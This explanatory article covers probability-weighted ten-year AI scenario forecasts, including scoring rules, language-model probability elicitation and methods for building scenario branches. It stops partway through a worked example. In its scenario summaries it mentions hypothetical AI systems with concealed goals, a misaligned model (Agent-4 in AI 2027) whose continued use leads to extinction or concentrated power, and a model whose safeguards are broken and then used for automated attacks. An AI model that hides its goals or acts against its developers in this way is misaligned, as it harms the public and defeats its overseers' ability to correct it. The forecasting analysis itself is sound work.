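# Ten-year scenario forecasts for frontier AI, with probabilities elicited from a language model

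## What a probability-weighted scenario forecast is

A probability-weighted scenario forecast is a set of alternative futures with a probability attached to each. People write such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because the next ten years could go very differently, and a ministry or company that prepares for only one future may well prepare for the wrong one. Until recently people supplied the probabilities, but since 2022 researchers have also been asking language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to supply them.

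A single question about AI can illustrate the difference between a prediction, a scenario and a probability distribution. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 how much AI will have changed human society by 2040. The panel answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

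A prediction names one outcome: by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did. It will turn out right or wrong.

A scenario is a description of a possible future path or end state. In one example, AI agents take over most office work by 2032, a power shortage then delays new data centres, robots reach factories late, and by 2040 historians rank AI alongside electricity. This shows how Level 8 might come about, but not yet how likely it is.

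A probability distribution divides 100% among all possible outcomes. The panel's experts gave, on average, 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, which leaves 30% for Level 7 and below. The branches of a forecast are outcomes like these, which exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

The distribution includes much that the headline prediction leaves out. The experts consider Level 8 the most likely branch, but they give it less than a 50% chance. It was also their most likely branch nine months earlier, so the headline prediction stayed the same even though they had since moved probability towards the higher levels.

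A full scenario forecast gives each branch a description and a probability. It also needs resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding afterwards which branch came true. "As important as electricity" is a poor rule because two historians could disagree in good faith about whether it had been met. The Institute's rule for artificial general intelligence was stricter. It requires a commercial AI system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

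### Scoring a probability

Forecasts without numbers are nearly impossible to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context, and that a forecaster who seems wrong can always claim that the event almost happened or will still happen. Stating a probability removes that excuse, but no single outcome can show that "70%" was wrong.

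The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The last column below gives the average score for someone who always states the same probability for events that happen 70% of the time.

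| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The forecaster's honest probability scores best. In this example, an overconfident answer of 90% scores exactly as badly as a noncommittal 50%, and false certainty scores worse than both.

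Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Assessing calibration requires many forecasts.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely. Suppose 20 of 100 questions will turn out "yes", and the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened in the past, is 20%. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help distinguish the 20 events that will happen from the 80 that won't. A second forecaster answers 80% on 20 of the questions, of which 16 happen, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, and so gets a better Brier score, 0.07 compared with 0.16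 for the first.

When a forecaster is called "well calibrated", readers should always ask whether the forecasts also distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Forecasts about AI have the added problem of an uncertain base rate. Technologies on the scale of electricity or agriculture are so few that the rate depends mostly on which ones a forecaster counts.

### Scenario planning and forecasting tournaments

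A probability-weighted scenario forecast combines written scenarios with estimates of how likely they are. Scenario writing and probability estimation developed separately, and for a long time scenario writers were reluctant to use probabilities.

Analysts used scenarios before they attached probabilities to them. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, began using scenarios in the 1950s to show the Air Force different paths to a nuclear war. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Following one in detail gives the analyst a feeling for the branching points, where a critical choice changes the course of events. Kahn said explicitly that a scenario is not a predictive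 device, and he warned against considering only the most probable situations, since history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible.

Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought Kahn's method into business. Millett notes that they came to use "scenario" to mean an alternative end state, regardless of the steps that led to it. AI forecasters use both this sense and the earlier one. Wilson's team assigned probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market in 1980, but Wack refused to assign any to Shell's scenarios for the oil market. Whether scenarios should have probabilities has been in dispute ever since.

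Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. In his view, forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts work until the world shifts, which is when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Shell began trying scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. It still publishes them without probabilities. Surge, one of the three scenarios in Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), describes a world transformed by AI, and the accompanying notice warns readers not to treat any of the three as a forecast.

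The probabilities come from a different tradition. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how deeply eminent analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war, and he started collecting predictions that could later be checked. By 2005 he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical rules.

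Tetlock's next study gave forecasters more incentive to be accurate. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments in which five university teams competed on Brier scores. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. The team won, and each year it grouped its most accurate 2% of forecasters together. These were the first superforecasters, a term that now covers anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Some of the experts the project consulted thought the superforecasters had been lucky and would fall back towards the average, but Tetlock and colleagues found no such decline from one year to the next.

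But the superforecasters earned that record on short-range questions. Most of the tournament's questions were about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and the organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

Researchers brought language models into this second tradition in 2022, when *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* introduced Autocast. It pairs thousands of old tournament questions with a store of news articles, so that a model can answer each question from the news of the time. The best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right. However, the answer to an old question may already be in the model's training text. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, and a correct "forecast" of anything before that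 date may be memory.

A live tournament avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers yet. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus from July to October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 averaged a Brier score of 0.20. The median forecast of the human crowd scored 0.07, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. With so few questions, GPT-4's small lead over the 50% strategy could have been due to chance. Three years later, the best specialised systems score about as well as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months.

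### What a language model does when it states a probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It is first trained on an enormous body of text to continue the text it is given, then trained further to give answers that people or automatic checks reward. When asked for the chance of some event by 2036, it produces "about 15%" by the same process as the words around it, and need not have looked up a stored belief or calculated anything. The choice of tokens is usually partly random, so the model can answer 15% the first time it is asked and 25% the second.

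*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the sceptical case that a model has learned how people express confidence, rather than how often they are right when they do.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found evidence for part of that in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied a small model trained specially for forecasting, which answered each question and stated its confidence in the answer. When the stated confidence was 93%, the answer was right 70% of the time; at 75%, only 44%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate whether the answer would prove correct. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the stated numbers and 4.4 for the probe. Yet the two were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so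 the stated confidence reflected much of the information the model had, but was too high.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise treats stated confidence as an incomplete report of a richer signal inside the model. But in that experiment the internal signal was only slightly better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, so a model may not contain an accurate forecast that a better question could elicit.

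The strongest evidence on the other side comes from more capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. Each model answered 16 different prompts about every case, giving a probability for some and a decision or a bet for others. If a model acts as though it holds a belief, a single hidden number per case should be enough to predict all 16 answers, and for the best models it very nearly was. More usefully for forecasting, asking those models for a probability recovered over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power, though it recovered much less for weak models.

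This is good evidence that a strong model's "15%" is more than phrasing, since the number is consistent with how the model would choose or bet if asked. The number can still be wrong, because a model can consistently give a bad estimate, and none of these cases involved events years in the future.

A single answer also doesn't fully represent a model's forecast. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds. Sarfati and colleagues found that, in a larger model from the same family as their small forecaster, skipping the reasoning hardly changed the average confidence on a question. Both findings would make sense if the model reaches a central estimate from the question alone and reasoning moves individual answers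 above or below it.

### Waiting until 2036

A ten-year forecast made in December 2026 resolves in December 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of a similarly long-range forecast. The blogger asked two commercial forecasting systems how likely it is that the rate of common colds will halve by 2040. Each system is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through searching and reasoning in stages. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is some evidence for the estimates, but forecasters who read the same published material can share the same mistake, and the outcome won't be known for fourteen years.

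The same systems assigned probabilities of 1% and 2.2% to a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The blogger, who wants such a treaty, did not believe these estimates, arguing that nobody has tested the systems on questions of this kind. That may be wishful thinking or sound judgement, and there is no track record that could settle which.

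Testing models on past decades can't supply the missing track record either. If a present-day model were asked to forecast, as if it were 2016, how AI would develop by 2026, the test would be compromised because its training text describes what happened. A model whose knowledge really did stop in 2016 would be far weaker, so its score would be little evidence of how well its successors forecast. Even in 2036 the outcome will be limited evidence, because a single set of branches resolves only once. If the branch that happens is one to which the model gave 35%, that is compatible with excellent judgement and with none. Anyone who wants to use a model's ten-year probabilities before then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the probabilities are consistent with one another and how well the same model forecasts questions that resolve sooner.

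## Dividing the next ten years of AI into branches

A set of scenarios can be assigned probabilities only if the scenarios don't overlap, cover every possible outcome, and have a date and resolution criteria. Many published AI scenarios fail at least one of these conditions, often because their writers wrote them for another purpose.

The probabilities of overlapping scenarios can't simply be added. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to "AI causes mass unemployment by 2036" and 40% to "China leads the world in AI by 2036". Both could happen, so the chance of at least one is 80% minus the chance of both, which the forecaster hasn't stated. The two numbers are fine as answers to separate questions, but they can't be the probabilities of two branches in a set that must total 100%.

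If a list of scenarios leaves out possible outcomes, the probabilities given to the listed scenarios will be too high. Suppose the listed scenarios should have a combined probability of 60%. A forecaster who has to make them add up to 100% will scale each one up by two-thirds, so a 30% scenario becomes a 50% scenario. Adding an "anything else" branch fixes this, though a forecast that puts most of its probability there is not much use.

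The date and the resolution criteria, as with any forecast, let people decide afterwards which scenario came true.

Forecasters draw branches for AI in four main ways, and each method runs into trouble in a different place.

### Crossing the uncertainties

One way to divide the future into branches is to start with the main uncertainties. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), British officials worked with more than 70 experts in 2023 to identify five "critical uncertainties" about AI in 2030: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one, they drew an axis between two plausible extremes. Choosing one end of every axis gives a rough sketch of a future, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sketches.

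The officials then used morphological analysis, a technique for finding which outcomes can occur together. They compared each outcome with every other and threw out the combinations they considered implausible or incoherent. If high capability could never occur with low adoption, for example, that alone would rule out 8 of the 32 combinations, whatever the outcomes on the other three axes. The analysis left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the 5 they thought most diverse and informative, and the officials wrote those up as narratives.

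The June 2026 update has six axes, because the old adoption axis combined how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Each axis now runs from 1 to 5. In two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Both score 1 for capability, but they differ in how widely companies and countries share the technology (3 for Slow Burn, 5 for Open Frontier) and in security (4 for Slow Burn, 2 for Open Frontier). In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and the two scenarios differ mainly in whether people keep their jobs. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems have concealed goals.

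These scenarios have a date but fail the other three conditions, and the officials acknowledge most of this. They write that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, that the real future will include elements of each, and that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of their work. The scenarios are meant to let a department test a policy against five contrasting futures, and they can overlap and still serve that purpose.

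The five scenarios leave out some possible futures. The vote that cut 13 combinations to 5 favoured variety, so the 8 dropped may include futures more likely than some of those kept. The officials generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted. They concede that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could leave very capable AI largely unused, but none of the scenarios describes this. Progress doesn't stop in any of them either, since even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. All five also exclude intervention by the British government, because departments are meant to test policies against them, although the government will surely intervene in reality.

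One way round the problem is to use the scenarios as a guide and assign probabilities to specific questions instead. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, built four scenarios for 2030 from two uncertainties: how suddenly AI takes off, and whether companies and countries cooperate. They asked experts which developments would push the world towards each scenario, ranked the answers, and wrote forecasting questions about the most important ones. The questions needed exact terms, so they defined a "moderate catastrophe", for example, as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Questions like this can be resolved, unlike "Open Frontier", though only five or six people answered the average question.

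### Writing a history with a fork in it

Another method is to write a single history of the future, date by date, until it reaches a decision that could go either way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then what would follow from it, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from over 100 people.

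The scenario branches when OpenBrain finds evidence that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. The company continues at full speed in the "race" ending and shuts Agent-4 down in the "slowdown" ending. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas a scenario forecast tries to predict what will happen. *AI 2027* supports that claim with dates and figures that readers can check as time passes. For 2026, it gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion and puts AI's share of American power capacity at 2.5%. Writing events in sequence also makes forecasters work out what each one would lead to. Forecasters who use a table of crossed axes can describe 2030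 without explaining how the world gets there.

The two endings of AI 2027 leave out most possible futures. Both follow the same long chain of events, so neither covers a future that departs from that chain early. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought such futures likely. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think it much more likely than not that artificial general intelligence will arrive later. They also thought that AI might advance through the story's 2027 stages up to about five times faster or slower than they described.

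The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since added a scenario that neither of the original endings covers. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind it. More scenarios like this would help readers imagine more of the possibilities, but they would cover all of them only if someone added a branch for the rest.

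Nothing in how Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the two endings of *AI 2027* suggests that they are about equally likely. They say they reached the race ending without aiming for any particular outcome, then wrote the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, considers the race the only realistic ending of the two. The critic calls the slowdown an "exercise in hope" that depends on "wildly optimistic miracles", but acknowledges that it wasn't meant to be realistic. Kokotajlo's team later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* to describe what it thinks should happen, with the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence until 2040. Using all three endings as branches would mix a forecast with a hope and a recommendation.

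The fork itself is worth keeping. "By the end of 2036, does a leading company find strong evidence that its best model is misaligned, and if so, does it stop using the model?" has three possible answers: it never finds such evidence, it finds it and stops, or it finds it and carries on. These would be proper branches if the question came with definitions of "leading" and "strong evidence" and a rule for cases involving several companies.

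Some scenario writers combine the narrative method with crossed uncertainties. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses morphological analysis to arrive at five scenarios, then tells each one as a dated story with alternative endings. In The Plateau, a shortage of good training data holds AI back until a company called FrontierAI gambles on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people keep using the cheap, modest AI they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival openly releases a similar model, and a research collective breaks that model's safeguards, after which hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of automated attacks. Since AI has hardly plateaued in the second ending, anyone asked for the probability of "The Plateau" would have to decide whether the name refers to the story's opening or to where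 the world ends up. The word "scenario" has had the same ambiguity between paths and end states since the 1970s.

### Ranking the outcomes on a ladder

A ladder avoids overlap by sorting futures according to a single quantity. One example is the Technological Richter Scale, which the Forecasting Research Institute used for the question about 2040 described earlier. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025, answered that question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offered them six levels of impact. The scale places credit cards at Level 7, the video recorder at Level 6 and a leading brand of windscreen wipers at Level 5.

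The Institute has asked the panel the question twice and reported the first results in *Introducing LEAP*. The table shows the average probability for each group of levels.

| AI's impact by the end of 2040 | Experts, summer 2025 | Experts, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below (credit cards, social media) | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 (electricity, cars) | 31% | 35% | 34% |
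| Level 9 or 10 (agriculture, the rise of humans) | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

Some of the change could come from different people answering. Among those who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the general public. Individual opinions shifted more than these averages suggest, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The averages also need careful reading because the scale is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it imitates. A forecaster who is certain of Level 8 and one who is split evenly between Levels 6 and 10 have the same expected level but should prepare for very different outcomes.

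The ladder does well on three of the conditions, because AI can't be at two levels at once, every plausible level is listed, and the date is the end of 2040. It fails on resolution. In the first wave, Murphy and colleagues told the panel that the question would not be resolved "as it is inherently subjective". They had no way to reward accuracy, so they offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

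A single ladder also puts very different futures at the same level. Level 10 is an event that alters the fate of the planet, which could mean human extinction or an end to disease and poverty. A government therefore can't judge how worried to be from the experts' 11% for Level 10. It would need a further question that separates good changes from bad ones.

### Growing a tree from questions

The fourth method builds the branches from yes-or-no questions. Each question is a node with exactly one correct answer, so the branches don't overlap and together they cover every outcome. Three questions give up to eight branches. Choosing the questions is hard, because the answers to most questions about AI would barely change anyone's view of what comes later.

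In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change a forecast of extinction from AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. This was the "ultimate question". The participant then suggested events that would be increasingly strong signs of danger, typically one by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070, though participants who expected faster progress could choose earlier years. For each event, the participant estimated the chance of extinction if that event happened.

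To qualify as a node, an event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, which could be conditional on the previous node, and it had to substantially shift the participant's answer to the ultimate question. The researchers later combined likelihood and size of shift in a measure called value of information, which is how much, on average, learning whether the event happens would change a forecaster's answer. In a simplified example of why both parts matter, a forecaster puts the ultimate question at 10% and is considering three possible nodes.

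| Chance that the node happens | Ultimate question if it does | Ultimate question if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |

In the first row, the forecaster has a 20% chance of moving up by 20 points and an 80% chance of moving down by 5, so the average size of the move is 8 points. The node in the second row would be a terrible shock, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster usually learns almost nothing by asking about it. The node in the third row could easily go either way, but the outcome hardly matters.

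A team of question writers turned rough ideas from the interviews, such as AI systems taking away people's rights, into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. They considered how each question, as worded, might resolve "yes" in a harmless case or "no" in a serious one, and adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable. The question about rights resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year.

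Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their minds. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and 9 of the 13 were more informative than all 10. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. That figure is rough, because there were only eight forecasters and they made some of their estimates in under a minute. But it is believable that the new questions are more informative, since people usually choose popular questions because the events are interesting in themselves.

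The most informative node was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Knowing the answer would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, on average. The best of the popular questions would remove 0.3%. Nodes might be more informative when the ultimate question is ten years away instead of seventy-five, but McCaslin and colleagues didn't test that.

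Trees meet all four conditions, but they take a lot of work to build. The study used 24 interviews and 75 carefully written questions, and the researchers suggest that language models might do some of this work. The choice of nodes also depends on who is choosing. The experts in the study, most of whom were very worried about AI, found questions about advanced capabilities and alignment informative, while the more sceptical superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. Any event that falls below the 10% threshold is included in the "no" side of another question, where a reader will not see it. That may be acceptable when the aim is to learn as much as possible from a few questions, but a planner who worries mainly about rare disasters should add nodes for them anyway.

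### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The institute that developed conditional trees also produced the clearest example of how branches can go wrong. In the first wave of LEAP, Murphy and colleagues gave the panel three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people used it that way. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it about as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost.

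| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Science | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come from humans | Rapid improvements to existing technologies, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
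| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

On average, the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow scenario 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. A later survey of economists reused the three scenarios, so the problems with them affect more than one panel.

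The most visible problem was with the slow scenario, which was the lowest option because panelists could not choose "none of these". Murphy and colleagues summarised it as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Critics thought it was far too ambitious for a lowest option, especially in its description of robots, and one critic put the chance of AI achieving even this much by 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

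The authors replied that the question asks which scenario *best matches* reality. A world with less progress than the slow scenario is still closer to it than to the other two, so every possible future can be assigned to one of the three. They had deliberately kept the question short and used other questions, such as the Richter Scale, to cover the extremes. They added that some respondents took the opposite view from the critics and thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

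This defence closes the gap, but it changes what "slow" means. The label now covers everything from a complete halt to a point somewhere between the slow and moderate descriptions, and the 28% is the probability of that whole range. Anyone who quotes it as the chance of the world described in the slow column is misreporting it. The authors accepted that they should have included "best matches" when they presented the results.

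Events since then have supported the authors on software but exposed a different weakness. By February 2026, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, but this is roughly what the slow scenario requires, almost five years early. A panelist voting in 2030 could well see software that fits the rapid scenario and robots that fit the slow one. The question told panelists to choose the best match "in sum", without saying how to weigh progress in one area against progress in another. Two people could agree about every fact and still vote for different scenarios, so the branches overlap in practice, even though each voter can pick only one.

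The most serious mistake was to report the forecasts as probabilities of the scenarios. Respondents had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in a December 2030 survey, but Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

A predicted vote share and a probability are different quantities. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would vote "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would vote "rapid" if it didn't, then

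expected vote share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Two experts can expect the same share of the panel to vote "rapid" even if their probabilities of rapid progress differ by a factor of more than four. One expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and think the panel would be unanimous and right whatever happened. The expected share is then 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. Another might give it a 5% chance, but think that 80% of the panel would vote "rapid" if it happened and 20% would if it didn't. The expected share is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

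The first expert could also reasonably have answered 0%. That expert thinks the vote for "rapid" will be either 100% or zero, and that zero is much more likely, so a respondent who named the most likely result would write 0%. The expected share of 23% is the best answer under the squared-error rule that Murphy and colleagues use to score point estimates.

Nobody knows how many panelists worked through this after reading three long descriptions. At least one later said he had answered with a probability, and others may have done the same. Misreading was a real risk, as the researchers had to drop a question about AI in schools from a later wave because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways.

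Readers raised the problem in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the authors changed the wording there and in the paper. In the corrected version, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The authors defended the question itself, arguing that a vote gives them something to score forecasts against when no objective answer exists, and that the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any one expert's. They also pointed out that their main findings rested on many other questions. Those are fair points, but correcting the wording doesn't show what the respondents had in mind when they answered. It is safest to treat the 23% as a sign that experts took rapid progress seriously, and not to use it as a probability in any calculation.

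The Institute could have gotten a usable number by asking for the probability that "rapid" would get more votes than either alternative, instead of the size of the vote, because that event will either happen or not. It asked this kind of question in 2026, when it requested the probability that more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

The same rule could give a ten-year forecast three branches: the panel first agrees by the end of 2030, first agrees between 2031 and 2036, or has not agreed by the end of 2036. Every future falls into exactly one of these. The last branch is very broad and covers both a long stagnation and a near miss, so a forecaster could divide it again with a node about, say, whether AI can do most remote office work. The details about novels and dishwashers could still illustrate what life in each branch might be like, but nobody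 would have to weigh them against one another to decide which branch had come true.

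## Attaching probabilities to the branches and combining them

Many professional scenario writers refuse to put probabilities on their scenarios, while forecasters think a set of scenarios is unfinished without them. The choice matters for AI because the two groups disagree most about events with little base-rate evidence, and a ten-year AI forecast covers such events.

### The dispute over numbers

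The case against probabilities rests on what the Government Office for Science calls deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. Its officials contrast this with risk and hold that calculating probabilities can't resolve it. Unlike a roulette player, who can list every pocket before betting, someone forecasting AI in 2036 can't list every possible future, so percentages that add up to 100% wrongly suggest that the list is complete. There is also no way yet to check whether a forecaster's ten-year probabilities are calibrated.

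Scenario planners also worry about how probabilities affect the people who use them. A former colleague at Shell recalled that Pierre Wack called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Millett records the objection that once managers see which scenario is most likely, they tend to plan for it, although the least likely one may contain the greatest threat or opportunity. Planners also object that a team can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but seldom on how probable it is, so asking for probabilities can divide a group that the exercise was supposed to bring together.

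This position still has defenders. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports a controlled experiment testing a version of scenario planning that gets people to consider surprising extremes. Derbyshire offers this version as a complement to conventional risk analysis, which is a more modest claim than Wack's.

Forecasters reply that a scenario without a probability can't be weighed against the cost of preparing for it, or found wrong. Suppose a ministry could spend £5 million now on a measure that would save £40 million if AI progress turned out to be rapid, and nothing otherwise. On average, the measure pays for itself if the probability of rapid progress is above 5/40, or 12.5%. A description of rapid progress isn't enough to judge whether the probability is that high. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since officials who disagree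 about whether the probability is 20% or 50% can still agree to spend the money.

Millett adds that, in his experience, teams and executives gravitate towards the scenarios that interest them most, even though planners in principle treat all scenarios equally. These favourites usually reflect the company's culture and its wishful thinking. He argues that having to state probabilities makes people look at likely scenarios they would rather ignore, and explain the assumptions behind their judgements. His complaint is plausible, though he is hardly neutral, since he had worked on at least 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that uses probabilities.

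*Simulation Trials vs. Scenarios* makes a harsher criticism, based on decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It compares scenario analysis without probabilities to learning to swim without getting wet, and warns that a few causal stories distract people from everything else that could happen.

It is hard to avoid probabilities. Some planners tell managers to consider all scenarios equally likely, but this gives each of five scenarios a probability of 20%, which would change if someone added a sixth. The Government Office for Science leaves the likelihood of its scenarios out of scope, yet its key findings state that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, and that the market for the most advanced AI is expected to remain highly concentrated. These are also probability judgements, but nobody can score their accuracy because they have no numbers attached.

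Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice. Millett says scenarios should have probabilities when certain conditions are met, such as enough time and a team that is comfortable with the numbers. For AI over ten years, scenarios without numbers are good for discovering what might happen and for finding policies that work tolerably well in every case. When a decision depends on how likely a branch is, someone has to supply a probability, and the branches should include "anything else" to allow for futures that nobody has imagined.

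### Combining probabilities on a tree

The arithmetic needs only two rules. Take a tree with two nodes, invented here for illustration along with all its numbers:

- **A:** AI does most AI research unaided by the end of 2031.
- **B:** a binding international limit on training the most advanced AI models exists by the end of 2036.

A forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5. If A happens, the forecaster thinks governments will be alarmed enough that B has a 0.3 chance. If A doesn't happen, the forecaster gives B only a 0.1 chance. In symbols, P(A) = 0.5, P(B | A) = 0.3 and P(B | not A) = 0.1, where the vertical bar means "given that".

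The chain rule gives the probability of following a path through the tree:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The law of total probability then adds up every path that ends in B:

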